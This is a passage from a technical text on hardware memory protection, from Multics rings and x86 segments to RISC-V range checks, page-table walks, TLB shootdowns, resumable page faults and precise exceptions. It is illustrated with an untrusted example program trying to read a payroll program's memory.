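- *Economy*: protection costs so little that cost does not affect the choice of protection, and users with simple needs do not pay for sophisticated features.
- *Simplicity*: people can understand the mechanism completely, which is the best way to become confident that nobody can get around it.
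- *Programming generality*: programmers can combine procedures, or change their protection, without altering the insides of those procedures.

Multics shows how slow ring crossings can weaken security. The 645 had no hardware for rings, so the kernel kept a separate descriptor segment for each ring, and every crossing caused a trap so that software could switch between them. Because crossings were slow, developers put whole packages in ring 0 when only a small part of each needed protection. The terminal package, for example, needed full privileges only to copy data through shared buffers and to start the device.

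In 1973, Saltzer counted about 400 of the system's 2,000 modules in the most protected area. They averaged 200 lines each, so an error in any of roughly 80,000 lines could compromise the whole system. He blamed the amount of code partly on haste and poor understanding of some subsystems, and thought restructuring and better hardware might cut it to as little as a tenth.

The next Multics computer, the Honeywell 6180, performed the ring checks in hardware. According to Saltzer, a call to a protected subsystem then took no longer than an ordinary procedure call. This applied to calls into a lower-numbered ring and the returns from them. A call into a higher-numbered ring still trapped to software, because the called procedure might lack permission to read its arguments and the hardware had no suitable way to create a temporary gate for the return.

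Rings did less well on functional capability. Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledged that rings are a restricted form of domains, although the designers had originally thought of them as an extension of user and supervisor modes. A general system would let any two domains protect themselves from each other, but a ring is protected only from higher-numbered rings. The *Multics System-Programmers' Manual* (1967) stated that "you must trust the segments in your own ring", since only the segments' flags give any protection within a ring.

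Suppose the owner of a program, P, wants it to call a commercial compression routine, Q, without letting Q read P's data. Q's author, in turn, does not want P to copy Q's secret tables. If Q runs in ring 3 and P in ring 4, Q is safe from P but can read P's data. Swapping the rings protects P but exposes Q's tables, and putting both in one ring protects neither. Schroeder and Saltzer called such programs mutually suspicious and conceded that rings within a single process cannot protect them from each other. The kernel can run P and Q as two processes with separate descriptor segments, but then P cannot use Q through a simple procedure call.

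Nesting the rings made the hardware practical. A service in ring 0 can automatically access any argument its caller can legitimately pass, so the processor does not have to grant permissions for each call. The fixed order also makes it easier for a designer to check that a system is complete.

### Rings and segments on x86

Intel's 286 processor of 1982 brought segment descriptors and four rings to personal computers. It also had a version of the Multics argument check. Two bits of each segment number hold a requested privilege level, and the processor checks access using the less privileged of that level and the current ring. The kernel has to execute a special instruction to set those bits correctly for an address it receives from a program, whereas Multics hardware carried the caller's ring along automatically.

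Most x86 kernels left rings 1 and 2 unused, partly because developers wrote Unix and Windows NT to run on several kinds of processor, some with only two modes. Page tables, which Intel added in the 386, also made the middle rings less useful. Each page-table entry has a single bit that separates user pages from supervisor pages, and rings 0, 1 and 2 all count as supervisor. A device driver in ring 1 could therefore overwrite the kernel's pages unless the system used segments to prevent it.

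Segments fell out of use for a similar reason. Page tables already protected memory, and programs in languages such as C usually treat an address as one number rather than a segment and an offset. Most 32-bit kernels therefore started every main segment at address 0 and made it cover the whole address space, so the segment checks no longer separated anything.

AMD's 64-bit version of x86 removed the starting addresses and length checks of the main segments in 64-bit mode. Two segment registers, FS and GS, keep a starting address, which operating systems use to find data private to each thread. Segment descriptors still help set the current ring.

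The change removed a tool that some hypervisors had used. On 32-bit x86, Xen ran guest kernels in ring 1 and used segment limits to keep them out of its memory. On 64-bit x86 without hardware support for virtual machines, it had to run guest kernels in ring 3 and use page tables to separate them from their own programs. Ordinary kernels also have no ring number in the pointer to help them check the addresses that programs pass in system calls.

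### Range checks on small RISC-V chips

Page tables take up memory, and looking up an entry can delay an access by an unpredictable amount. Both are drawbacks in a small controller that must respond on time. RISC-V therefore offers *physical memory protection*, an optional feature that uses a set of registers to check physical addresses without translating them.

A chip can have up to 64 entries, each with an address range and read, write and execute permissions. Ranges can be as small as 4 bytes, though some chips only support larger ones. Only machine mode, the most privileged mode, can change the entries. For every access from user or supervisor mode, the processor finds the lowest-numbered entry that covers any part of the access. It traps if no entry matches, or if the matching entry does not cover the whole access or does not permit it. Machine mode is normally exempt, but software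 can lock an entry so that it applies to machine mode too and stays in force until the chip resets.

Four entries are enough for P, one each for its instructions, input buffer, output buffer and working memory, with the same permissions as in Multics. The kernel rewrites the entries when it switches to another program. These checks extend the old bounds register to several ranges with separate permissions, but they do not relocate anything, so the kernel has to find contiguous physical memory for each range. A program that needs many scattered pieces can run out of entries.

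| Design | Smallest protected unit | Number of domains | Cost of changing domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 storage keys | Block of 2,048 bytes | 15 keys and a master key | The kernel loads a new program status word |
| Burroughs B5000 | One segment, such as an array | One for each program | The system points a register at another reference table |
| Multics on the Honeywell 645 | One segment | 8 rings per process | A trap, after which software switches descriptor segments |
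| Multics on the Honeywell 6180 | One segment | 8 rings per process | Same as a procedure call when entering a lower-numbered ring, a trap when calling a higher-numbered one |
| 32-bit x86 segments | One segment, as small as 1 byte | 4 rings, of which most kernels use 2 | A trap or a call through a gate, with a change of stack |
| RISC-V physical memory protection | 4 bytes or more, depending on the chip | No fixed limit, with one set of entries loaded per core | A trap to machine mode, which rewrites the entries |

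## Page tables: translating and checking every memory access

With the range registers on small RISC-V chips, each of P's buffers needs an unbroken stretch of real memory. *Paging* removes this restriction. The kernel divides a program's address space into blocks called *pages*, usually 4,096 bytes long, and divides real memory into *frames* of the same size. A *page table* records which frame holds each page, and any page can go in any frame. The program uses *virtual addresses*, and the processor translates each one into a *physical address*, a location in real memory.

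Each page-table entry contains a frame number and permissions, so translation produces both a physical address and a set of access rights, as the Intel manual chapter *Paging* explains. The processor must read the entry to find the data, so checking the permissions takes no extra memory access, and a program cannot skip the check.

The kernel usually keeps separate tables for each process. Address 0x402ABC can therefore refer to one frame when P runs and to another when the payroll program runs. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits.)

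### A four-level walk

Four-level paging on x86-64 translates 48-bit virtual addresses. These cover 2³⁶ pages of 4,096 bytes, so a single table with 8 bytes for each page would take up 512 GB per process. The tables therefore form a tree, and the kernel creates only the branches that a process uses. Intel's manual for system programmers (2023) gives the layout. Each table fills one frame and holds 512 entries. Nine bits of the address select an entry at each of the four levels, and the last 12 bits, the *offset*, select a byte within the page.

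Address 0x402ABC splits as follows:

| Address bits | Value | What the value selects | Memory that one entry covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 to 39 | 0 | Entry in the first-level table | 512 GB |
| 38 to 30 | 0 | Entry in a second-level table | 1 GB |
| 29 to 21 | 2 | Entry in a third-level table | 2 MB |
| 20 to 12 | 2 | Entry in a fourth-level table | 4 KB |
| 11 to 0 | 0xABC | Byte within the page | |

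A register called CR3 holds the physical address of the first-level table. Suppose that for P this is 0x100000. The processor then *walks* the tables:

1. It reads entry 0 of the first-level table, at 0x100000. The entry points to a table in frame 0x101.
2. It reads entry 0 of that table, at 0x101000, which points to a table in frame 0x102.
3. It reads entry 2 of that table. Each entry takes 8 bytes, so this one is at 0x102010. It points to a table in frame 0x103.
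4. It reads entry 2 of that table, at 0x103010, which names frame 0x1F3.
5. It appends the offset to the frame number, which gives the physical address 0x1F3ABC.

Four tables, or 16 KB, are enough for P if all its pages lie within the same 2 MB region.

### Permission bits and three accesses

Four bits in each entry control access:

| Bit | Name | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Present | If it is 0, the entry leads nowhere and the walk stops |
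| 1 | Writable | If it is 0, user mode cannot write to the memory below this entry |
| 2 | User/supervisor | If it is 0, user mode cannot use the memory at all |
| 63 | No-execute | If it is 1, the processor cannot fetch instructions from the memory (once the kernel has enabled this feature) |

A walk passes through four entries, whose bits may differ. Write W₁ to W₄ for the four writable bits, U₁ to U₄ for the user/supervisor bits and X₁ to X₄ for the no-execute bits. The processor combines them like this:

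- writable = W₁ AND W₂ AND W₃ AND W₄
- user = U₁ AND U₂ AND U₃ AND U₄
- no-execute = X₁ OR X₂ OR X₃ OR X₄

An upper-level entry can therefore remove permissions from everything below it but cannot add any. For example, the kernel can make 2 MB of addresses read-only by clearing the writable bit in one third-level entry. None of the four bits controls reading alone, so P can read every page it can use, including its instructions and its output buffer.

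Suppose the kernel gives P these pages. All of them have the user bit set, and the upper-level entries permit everything.

| Page starts at | Contents | Frame | Writable | No-execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0x400000 | Instructions | 0x1F0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0x402000 | Input buffer | 0x1F3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0x403000 | Output buffer | 0x1F4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0x404000 | Working memory | 0x2B0 | 1 | 1 |

P now tries three accesses.

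- **P loads from 0x402ABC.** All four entries are present and have the user bit set. The processor reads the byte at 0x1F3ABC.
- **P stores to 0x402ABC.** The walk reaches the same frame, but the last entry's writable bit is 0. The processor refuses the store, and the input buffer does not change.
- **P loads from 0x2A7000.** The payroll program's data is in frame 0x2A7, and P has somehow learned this number. But the processor treats 0x2A7000 as a virtual address, with indices 0, 0, 1 and 167. Entry 1 of P's third-level table is not present, so the walk stops there.

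When the processor refuses an access, it causes a *page fault*, a trap to the kernel. The kernel may then end the program or, if the page was only absent, supply it and let the program continue.

The last access is attempt (a), reading another program's memory. No other address would work better, because none of P's entries names frame 0x2A7.

The no-execute bit mainly protects a benign program from a bug that would make it run an attacker's data as instructions. It does little to confine P, whose own instructions are already hostile. The original 32-bit x86 page tables lacked this bit, and AMD added it with its 64-bit design.

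### The argument for isolation, premise by premise

The general claim is that P cannot reach memory that it cannot name. It rests on four premises:

1. The processor translates every access that P makes.
2. P cannot write to its own tables or to CR3.
3. The *translation lookaside buffer* (TLB), the processor's store of recently used translations, agrees with the tables.
4. The kernel filled in the tables correctly.

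Suppose P reaches a byte in some frame. The processor must have translated the access (premise 1), using a translation that matches an entry in P's tables (premise 3). P did not write that entry (premise 2), so the kernel did, and the entry is one that P should have (premise 4). P therefore reaches only memory that it may use.

**Translation of every access.** P cannot turn paging off, because that requires changing a control register, which is not possible in user mode. Instruction fetches go through translation too. *The Cost of Application-Class Processing* (2019) describes Ariane, a RISC-V core that looks for a translation in its TLBs on every instruction fetch and data access, and walks the page tables in hardware if it finds none.

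The premise covers only accesses that P's own instructions make. A disk controller that copies data into memory does not use P's tables, so the kernel has to control devices separately. When P makes a system call, the kernel's accesses go through page tables, but with supervisor rights, so attempt (e) remains possible.

The timing of the check also matters. Xiao, Zhang and Teodorescu (2019), in *SPEECHMINER*, modelled how x86 processors handle faults and ran tests on nine types of processor. In their model, a processor that refuses an instruction fetch never decodes the instruction. For a data access, the processor starts the permission check and the fetch at the same time, and the data may arrive first. The processor then discards the result, so P never receives it in a register, but later instructions may already have used it. The premise therefore holds for the results a program officially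 receives, but not for everything that happens inside the chip.

Loading CR3 is a privileged operation. The page tables themselves are in ordinary memory, and P is prevented from writing to them only because no entry gives it write access to the frames that hold them.

A single bad entry can undo this. Intel describes a first-level entry that points back to its own table. Some kernels use such an entry to edit page tables through ordinary virtual addresses. Suppose entry 511 of P's first-level table points back to 0x100000, and the kernel has set its user and writable bits by mistake. P then stores to an address with indices 511, 0, 0 and 2:

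- Entry 511 leads back to the first-level table, which the processor now uses as a second-level table.
- Entry 0 of that table leads to frame 0x101, which the processor uses as a third-level table.
- Entry 0 of that table leads to frame 0x102, which the processor uses as a fourth-level table.
- Entry 2 of that table names frame 0x103, which the processor treats as a page of data.

Frame 0x103 holds P's real fourth-level table. P can write a new entry 5 in that table, pointing to frame 0x2A7, and then read the payroll data at address 0x405000.

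The hardware cannot recognise a page-table entry that is valid but wrong. If the kernel mistakenly puts frame 0x2A7 in P's table, the processor will let P read it. The kernel must also clear each frame before reassigning it, or the new owner can read the previous owner's data even when every entry is correct. The code that assigns frames and fills in tables is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

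### Stale translations

A four-level walk reads memory up to four times before the program's own access. On early x86 processors, which had at most two levels of tables, a walk took at most two reads, according to *TLB and Pagewalk Performance in Multicore Architectures with Large Die-Stacked DRAM Cache* (2020). The TLB avoids most of these reads. Each of its entries holds a page number, the matching frame number and the combined permissions from all four levels. If the TLB has an entry for a page, the processor can use that entry without reading the tables. Otherwise, as Xiao and colleagues describe, the processor tries a second TLB, then a cache of upper-level entries, and finally the tables in memory.

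The TLB does not update when the page tables change, so the kernel has to remove outdated entries when it takes a page away from P or makes one read-only. Otherwise, P may keep using a permission it should have lost. The kernel can add a page without removing any entries, because the processor never stores a translation for an absent page. It can also make a read-only page writable without removing the outdated entry, which can cause one unnecessary page fault, but the fault itself removes the entry.

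On x86, the kernel can remove the entry for one page with the instruction INVLPG, or it can empty the TLB. Both methods protect the memory and differ only in speed. *The TLB*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the trade-off. Emptying the TLB is quick, but it also removes useful entries, which the processor has to look up again. Removing entries one at a time avoids this but may take many more instructions. The better choice depends partly on what the TLB contains, which the kernel cannot determine, so Linux uses an adjustable threshold to choose between them.

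Machines with several cores are the hardest case because each core has its own TLB. Suppose P runs two *threads*, streams of instructions that share memory, on cores 0 and 1. Both threads have used the page at 0x404000, which is in frame 0x2B0.

1. The thread on core 0 asks the kernel to take the page back.
2. The kernel clears the present bit in P's table and executes INVLPG on core 0.
3. The kernel gives frame 0x2B0 to the payroll program, which stores salaries there.
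4. The thread on core 1 loads from 0x404000. Core 1's TLB still maps that page to frame 0x2B0, so P reads the salaries.

Attempt (a) has succeeded even though the page tables are correct. P could overwrite the salaries too, since the old entry permits writing.

To prevent this, the kernel must not reuse the frame until every core that might hold the old translation has removed it. Waiting is not enough, because a TLB may keep an entry for a long time. The kernel also cannot assume that the TLB has no entry for a page that P never used. Intel warns that the processor may store translations for accesses that it predicted but the program never made.

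Removing a translation from all the cores is called a *TLB shootdown*. Intel gives a simple but inefficient procedure in which all cores but one stop, the remaining core changes the tables, every core removes its outdated entries, and then they all continue. According to *numaPTE* (2024), a paper on machines with several processor chips, the removal instructions work only on the core that executes them, so the operating system must interrupt each other core individually. *Victima* (2023), a proposal for storing more translations on the chip, puts the time for a shootdown on the order of microseconds, long enough for a core to execute thousands of instructions.

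*Skip TLB flushes for reused pages within mmap's* (2024) describes two ways Linux reduces this overhead. Linux groups requests to remove entries, since removing many takes almost as long as removing one. It also records which cores are running each program and interrupts only those. These optimizations make the third premise depend on more kernel code. If the record wrongly omits a core, that core keeps its old translation.

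Arm processors have an instruction that removes entries from other cores' TLBs without interrupting the cores. *Relaxed virtual memory in Armv8-A (extended version)* (2022) explains that, on those cores, it also cancels unfinished instructions that had started to use the old translation. The kernel still has to issue the TLB instruction at the right point and wait for it to finish before reusing the frame.

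### The kernel in every address space

P's tables have traditionally mapped the kernel's pages as well as P's own, usually in the upper half of the address space and with the user bit set to 0. SYSCALL changes the ring and the program counter but not CR3, so the processor fetches the kernel's first instruction through P's tables, which must therefore map at least the kernel's entry routine. Mapping the whole kernel makes system calls faster, because they don't require changing tables or losing TLB entries, and the kernel can read P's buffers at the addresses that P passes to it.

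This arrangement takes little memory. The upper half of the address space uses 256 entries of the first-level table, and these can point to the same lower-level tables in every process. The kernel can also mark its pages as *global*, so their TLB entries normally stay in place when it switches to another process.

But it also means that when P loads from a kernel address, the walk finds a valid translation, and only the user bit stops the access. The Meltdown attack of 2018 got around this check on many processors, and kernel developers responded by moving most kernel mappings into separate page tables.

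Sharing an address space is also dangerous because supervisor mode can by default use P's pages, so P can place code or data there for a faulty kernel to use. Suppose a bug lets P overwrite an address stored in kernel memory that the kernel will later jump to. P can change it to 0x400000, where its own instructions are, and when the kernel jumps there, the processor runs them in ring 0. This gives P full privileges even though it never executed a privileged instruction in user mode.

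Two processor features address this:

- *Supervisor-mode execution prevention* (SMEP) causes a page fault if the processor tries to fetch an instruction from a user page while in supervisor mode. The jump to 0x400000 then fails.
- *Supervisor-mode access prevention* (SMAP) does the same for loads and stores. It stops a kernel that follows a corrupted pointer to a false data structure in P's memory.

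The kernel has to access P's memory for many system calls, so it can suspend SMAP by setting a flag. It sets the flag just before copying data to or from P's memory and clears it afterwards. Linux has supported SMAP since version 3.7, released in December 2012.

SMAP does not prevent attempt (e), because it allows the kernel to read its own pages. SMAP also protects virtual addresses, not physical frames. Many kernels map all of physical memory into supervisor pages, which gives P's data a second address. SMAP does not stop the kernel from following a corrupted pointer that contains this second address.

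A separate setting, *write protect*, determines whether the writable bit also applies to the kernel. When it is off, the kernel can write to read-only pages, so P could use a system call to read a file into its read-only input buffer, and the kernel would overwrite the buffer. When write protect is on, the kernel's store causes a page fault.

### Page size and the cost of switching

All the bytes in a page have the same permissions. If P's input is 1,000 bytes long, P can also read the other 3,096 bytes of the page, so the kernel must not leave anything private there. Unlike the B5000's descriptors, page tables do not catch a program that reads past the end of an array but stays within the page.

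x86-64 also has pages of 2 MB and, on some processors, 1 GB. With a 2 MB page, the walk ends at the third level and the remaining 21 bits of the address form the offset. One TLB entry then covers 512 times as much memory as an entry for a 4 KB page, which helps programs that use a lot of data. But permissions become much less precise. All four of P's pages lie between 0x400000 and 0x5FFFFF, so a single 2 MB page would cover them all. The kernel could not then make the input buffer read-only and leave the output buffer writable.

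Page tables also slow down switching from one process to another. The kernel loads CR3 with the address of the new process's tables. If TLB entries have no tags, the processor then removes all of them except those for global pages, so that the old process's translations no longer apply. If P uses 100 pages when it next runs, the processor may have to look up all 100 again, with as many as four reads for each. Translation takes time even without switching. *TLB and Pagewalk Performance in Multicore Architectures with Large Die-Stacked DRAM Cache* reports that, in total, translation reduces the number of instructions completed per clock cycle by up to 10% for some workloads.

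Tags avoid most of the repeated lookups. On x86-64, the kernel can give an address space a 12-bit number called a *process-context identifier*. The processor tags each new TLB entry with the current number and uses only entries with that number, except those for global pages. When the kernel loads CR3, it can tell the processor to keep the existing entries, so P's translations may still be in the TLB when P runs again.

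A 12-bit number has only 4,096 values, so the kernel may have to reuse them. If it gives P a number that once belonged to the payroll program, it must remove the payroll program's old entries first. Otherwise P could use those translations to read the payroll program's memory. Tags also complicate shootdowns, because P's entries can remain on a core after P has stopped running there. If the kernel takes a page away from P in the meantime, it has to remove those entries before P runs on that core again.

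## Page faults that a program can resume from

A page fault can mean that a page is not in memory yet, or that the program is not allowed to use it. If the page is only absent, the kernel should supply it and resume the program as if nothing had happened. Resuming the program is harder than blocking the access, because the fault may interrupt an instruction that has already done part of its work.

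### Absent and forbidden pages on Atlas

The Atlas computer at Manchester University already had both kinds of fault. Its fast magnetic-core memory held about 16,000 words, and a slower magnetic drum held 96,000. On earlier machines, programmers had to write the instructions that moved data between fast and slow memory. *One-level storage system* (Kilburn, Edwards and colleagues, 1962) describes hardware that made the Atlas's core and drum look like a single memory.

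Atlas divided both stores into blocks of 512 words. The core had room for 32 blocks, and each of these positions had a *page address register* that held the number of the block currently there. When a program used an address, the hardware compared its block number with all 32 registers at once. There were three possible outcomes:

- One register matched, and the access went ahead.
- No register matched. This "non-equivalence" interrupted the program and saved the address. The supervisor, Atlas's operating system, found the block in a directory, had the drum copy it into an empty position, and set that position's register.
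- One register matched, but its *lock-out digit* was 1. The hardware refused the access, even though the data was in the core.

The drum took 12 milliseconds to turn and 2 to transfer a block, so a program waited between 2 and 14 milliseconds. The supervisor could run another program in the meantime. Atlas executed about half a million instructions per second, or some 7,000 during the longest wait. The supervisor also emptied a position for the next fault, using a "learning program" that chose the block to evict by comparing how long each block had been idle with its previous idle period.

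The lock-out digit kept programs from reading a block that was still being copied from the drum or a tape. It also separated programs from one another. The University of Edinburgh's *Virtual Memory* explains that the supervisor set the digits of a program's pages whenever it suspended that program. Manchester's next computer, MU5, instead added a four-bit process number to each register, so a program's addresses could match only its own pages.

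The two meanings are harder to tell apart on x86-64. The processor reports whether the page was absent or the access broke a permission, but the kernel can't decide what to do from that alone. P may have no right to use an absent page, and the kernel may intend to allow a store to a read-only page after making a copy. Because the page table only records what P can access at the moment, the kernel keeps its own list of the address ranges each process is entitled to use and checks it at every fault.

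### Restart, continuation and precise exceptions

After the kernel supplies the page, the processor must finish the interrupted instruction. It can *restart* the instruction, executing it again from the beginning. It can also use *continuation*, in which it saves its internal state when the fault occurs and later resumes the instruction from that point.

Restarting goes wrong if the instruction has already changed something that it uses. Arm processors have a store instruction that writes register X0 to the address in register X1 and then adds 8 to X1, which is convenient for filling a buffer. Suppose P uses it on its output buffer, with 7 in X0 and 0x403000 in X1, and the kernel has not yet supplied that page. On a badly designed processor, this could happen:

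1. The processor adds 8 to X1, which now holds 0x403008.
2. The store to 0x403000 causes a page fault.
3. The kernel supplies the page and restarts the instruction.
4. The processor stores 7 at 0x403008 and raises X1 to 0x403010.

Address 0x403000 never receives its 7, and everything P writes afterwards lands 8 bytes too far along. No second fault reveals the mistake.

Real Arm processors have to prevent this. *Relaxed exception semantics for Arm-A (extended version)* (Simner, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) explains that later instructions may use the new value of X1 even before the data for the store is ready. If the store faults, however, X1 must appear unchanged to the instructions that run after the fault.

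A *precise exception* is a trap at which every earlier instruction has completed and no later one has had a visible effect. Smith and Pleszkun (1988), in *Implementing Precise Interrupts in Pipelined Processors*, also require that the interrupted instruction has either completed or not started. If a page fault is precise and the faulting instruction has not started, the saved registers hold the state from just before that instruction, so the processor can safely restart it. Continuation lets a processor resume partway through an instruction, but it must save much more state.

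### Two processors to handle one fault

The Motorola 68000, a 1979 processor, could do neither. It relied on a separate memory management chip to translate addresses and report faults. After a fault, it saved seven 16-bit words on the kernel's stack: the status register, the program counter (two words), the address being accessed (two words), the first word of the instruction, and a description of the access.

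The Motorola patent *Virtual memory data processor* (Crudele, Zolnowsky and colleagues, 1984) explains that these saved words were ordinarily enough to find the cause of a fault but not to restore the processor's state. The 68000 ran each instruction as a series of smaller steps called *microinstructions*, and the saved words did not record which microinstruction it had reached or what intermediate results it was holding.

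The patent reviews how earlier machines restarted an instruction after a page fault. On some, the kernel worked out what the instruction had already changed and restored the registers, which was laborious even with a regular instruction set and often impossible with a more complex one. Other machines marked each step of an instruction as they completed it. When the kernel restarted the instruction, the hardware compared the old marks with the new ones and suppressed the effects of any step it had already performed.

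Apple's Lisa computer avoided the problem in software. According to a post in *mc68010+mc68451 Unix source?* (2016), wherever a recoverable fault might occur, Lisa programs used only one specific instruction, whose results after a fault were predictable. This works only if every program follows the restriction. An untrusted program may use any instruction, so the processor has to make all of them resumable.

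*Virtual Memory Using the MC68000 and the MC68451 MMU* (Scales, Motorola design note DC-001, 1982) proposes using two 68000s. The Executor runs the operating system and the programs, and the Fixer handles page faults. The note describes two ways to connect them, but Motorola had not built or tested the system.

In *bus-cycle rerun*, external circuits abort the Executor's memory access and halt the processor. The Fixer loads the page, and the Executor then repeats that one access. The 68000 already had signals for repeating an access, but it could not repair the fault itself while halted. It also could not repeat the indivisible read and write made by the test-and-set instruction, because repeating it might corrupt the locks that processors use to coordinate, so programs would have had to do without that instruction.

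Scales preferred *bus-cycle suspension*, which allows every instruction. The 68000 waits during each access until the memory signals that it has finished, and it will wait as long as necessary. A fault then proceeds as follows:

1. The Executor uses an address that the memory management chip cannot translate. The chip reports a fault, and the memory sends no signal, so the Executor waits.
2. Electronic switches disconnect the Executor from the shared wiring and let the Fixer run.
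3. The Fixer asks the memory management chip what kind of fault occurred. If the page is merely absent, it saves the page being replaced to disk if a program has modified it, loads the new page, and updates the translation.
4. The Fixer writes to a special location, which disconnects it and reconnects the Executor.
5. The memory completes the original access, and the Executor continues.

The Executor never takes a trap, so there is no instruction to restart. The memory management chip signals an absent page in the same way as an address outside the program's memory, so the Fixer has to distinguish them. If the program had no right to the address, or tried to write to protected memory, the Fixer forces an ordinary error on the Executor. Crudele and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that the fault ties up both processors. On Atlas, another program could run while a page was fetched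 from the drum, but here the Executor sits idle until its page arrives.

Apollo Computer's workstations are the best-known example of a two-processor design. Fogelstrom (1994), in *Re: CTIX architecture*, a mailing list reply, explained that the first of their two 68000s stalled while the second brought in the page. This corrected a version of the story in which both processors ran the same program one instruction apart, so that the second could take over when the first faulted. Cole (2015), in *cctech Digest, Vol 13, Issue 5*, recalled the same arrangement on the Masscomp MC-500, where the processors were called the "executor" and the "fixer", and believed that the original Apollo used it too. Cole credited the idea to Forest Baskett. A post in *Unix use of VAX protection modes* also credits Baskett, dates his paper to about 1980, and says that it seems to be lost.

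The stalled-processor account rests on recollections, though they agree with each other and with the method that Scales considered practical. Computer History Museum's *Apollo Domain DN100 workstation* confirms that the 1981 model had two 68000s. Apollo Computer's *Apollo DOMAIN Architecture* (1981) describes a central processing unit made of multiple 68000s and a system that loads pages on demand, but doesn't explain how the processors shared the work. Apollo later moved to the 68010, which needed no second processor. An industry report, *Apollo Domain Systems*, lists the DN420 and DN600 among the models based on the 68010.

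### Continuation on the 68010

The 68010's designers chose continuation, according to MacGregor and Mothersole (1983), in *Virtual Memory and the MC68010*. The patent, which also lists MacGregor as an inventor, describes the method for a processor that closely resembles the 68000 but saves 26 words instead of seven:

1. When an access faults, the processor copies its position in the microinstructions and its intermediate results into spare registers. It has to do this first because it needs its own address circuits to save everything else.
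2. It writes the 26 words to the kernel's stack and enters the kernel's fault routine.
3. The kernel supplies the page and executes the instruction that returns from an exception.
4. The processor checks the format of the saved record and the version of the microinstructions that produced it. If either is wrong, it traps, because the saved position might refer to a different step on another version of the chip.
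5. It reloads its internal state, repeats the failed access, and finishes the instruction.

If an instruction had already added 8 to a register before the fault, the processor does not add 8 again. The record must stay where P cannot write to it, because it determines what the processor does next.

The kernel can also perform the access itself, place the result in the saved record, and set a bit so that the processor does not repeat the access. A program can then read from a device that does not exist and get a plausible value. The design in the same patent makes every instruction that reads or changes the supervisor bit privileged, as Popek and Goldberg's condition for virtual machines requires.

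### Keeping faults precise when instructions finish out of order

A fast processor works on several instructions at once, and a short instruction may finish before a longer one that precedes it. If the longer instruction then causes a page fault, restarting from it can give wrong results. In an example from University of Virginia lecture slides, one instruction stores register R2 at address 0x7000, and the next adds 10 to R2. The store is slower, so R2 has already changed by the time the store causes a page fault. If R2 originally held 5, restarting from the store writes 15 to memory instead of 5 and leaves R2 at 25 instead of 15.

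Some early designers accepted imprecise exceptions in return for speed and simplicity. Smith and Pleszkun give the CDC 6600 and the Cray computers as examples, and note that these machines did not have virtual memory. The CDC STAR-100, which did have virtual memory, stored the partial results of unfinished instructions in a hidden area of memory and reloaded them later, much as the 68010 did on a smaller scale.

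Smith and Pleszkun compared five ways to make exceptions precise, using simulations based on the CRAY-1S. The simplest is to complete instructions in order, letting none change a register until all earlier ones are certain not to fault. In one of their examples, an integer addition that takes two clock cycles has to wait for an earlier floating-point addition that takes six. This method slowed the simulated machine by at least 16%.

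The other four methods let instructions finish in any order, and three of them cost as little as 3%. They use these structures:

- A *reorder buffer* holds finished results and copies them into the registers in program order. In a faster variant, later instructions can use results that are still in the buffer.
- A *history buffer* keeps the old value of each register that an instruction changes, so the processor can put it back after a fault.
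- A *future file* is a second set of registers. The processor updates it as results arrive and updates the official set in program order.

A reorder buffer holds the new value of R2 until the earlier store finishes. When the store faults, the processor discards the new value, and R2 still holds 5. The kernel supplies the page, and the restarted store writes the correct number. The processor also holds back each store until no earlier instruction can fault, because other processors and devices can read memory.

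The University of Crete's lecture notes for *CS425 Computer Systems Architecture* report that modern out-of-order processors typically have some form of reorder buffer. The buffer lets them guess which way a program will branch and discard the results if the guess was wrong.

### What precision means on Arm

The usual definition of a precise exception assumes that instructions execute in a single order that is the same for all observers. On a multicore chip, one core may see another's loads and stores take effect out of program order. Simner and colleagues examined how much of the definition still holds in that case. They discussed the intended behaviour with Arm's architects, wrote 61 small test programs, and ran tests on four single-board computers.

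An exception is not a barrier for memory accesses. A load that follows a system call in the program can take effect before an access that precedes the call, and accesses can even move across both the entry to the kernel and the return from it. In the normal configuration, however, the processor starts executing the handler's instructions only once the exception is certain to happen.

Arm's own definition also allows a faulting instruction to leave some effects behind. Suppose an instruction stores two values, one on a page that is present and one on a page that is absent. When the second store faults, the first location may contain an unpredictable value. If the kernel supplies the missing page and restarts the instruction, both stores happen and the unpredictable value is overwritten. Before then, however, the kernel's fault routine or another thread could read it.

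Simner and colleagues conclude that the purpose of precision is to let software resume meaningfully. Their mathematical model of Arm's exceptions agrees with their hardware tests, but they consider a general definition of precision an open problem, because it would have to include assumptions about what the fault handler and other threads read. A kernel that supplies pages on demand can rely on restarting instructions, but it should not treat memory at the moment of a fault as a perfect snapshot.

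### Why accelerators give up precision

A reorder buffer takes up chip area and energy that accelerator designers would rather use for arithmetic. *Superscalar Loop Processors* (Colagrande, Etterli and Benini, 2026) presents Schnizo, an experimental core for accelerators that run machine-learning and scientific programs. Schnizo executes the first two iterations of a loop in the normal order and records how the instructions depend on each other. After that, each arithmetic or memory unit repeats its own instructions without following a common order. Exceptions are precise in the ordinary modes but not in this fast mode.

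Schnizo does not change its official registers until the last pass, so a future version could respond to a fault by restarting the whole loop. This is risky because the loop may have already written to memory. A loop that adds arrays A and B and writes the sums to a separate array C can safely run again, because it writes the same sums. But if a loop that adds 1 to every element of A restarts, the elements it had already processed will increase by 2.

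GPUs often report exceptions imprecisely as well, according to Colagrande and colleagues. GPU programmers mostly use exceptions to find bugs or detect a failed computation, and some GPUs have slower debugging modes that report faults precisely. Even when a fault is imprecise, the hardware can still protect memory by blocking the access, but the system loses the ability to repair the cause and resume the program.

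### Supplying and copying memory at the last moment

Resumable faults let the kernel grant P more memory than it has set aside. If P asks for 1 GB of working memory, the kernel adds the range to its list and leaves the page-table entries absent. When P first writes to a page, the kernel clears a frame, enters it in the table and restarts the instruction. If P writes to only ten pages, it uses ten frames, plus a few for the page tables. The kernel can load a program file in the same way, reading in each page when P first reaches it.

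*Copy-on-write* uses the writable bit in place of the present bit. Suppose a service wants to run a thousand copies of P, each starting from the same prepared memory. The kernel points all the page tables at the same frames and clears the writable bits, while its own list records that every copy may write. When one copy stores to a shared page:

1. The processor refuses the store and causes a page fault.
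2. The kernel finds in its list that the store is legitimate. It copies the 4,096 bytes into a new frame.
3. It points that process's entry at the new frame, sets the writable bit, and removes old translations from the TLBs.
4. The processor restarts the store, which changes only the private copy.

The other 999 copies still read the original data. The service can reset the sandbox to its starting state by discarding the private frames, which is much faster than preparing it again.

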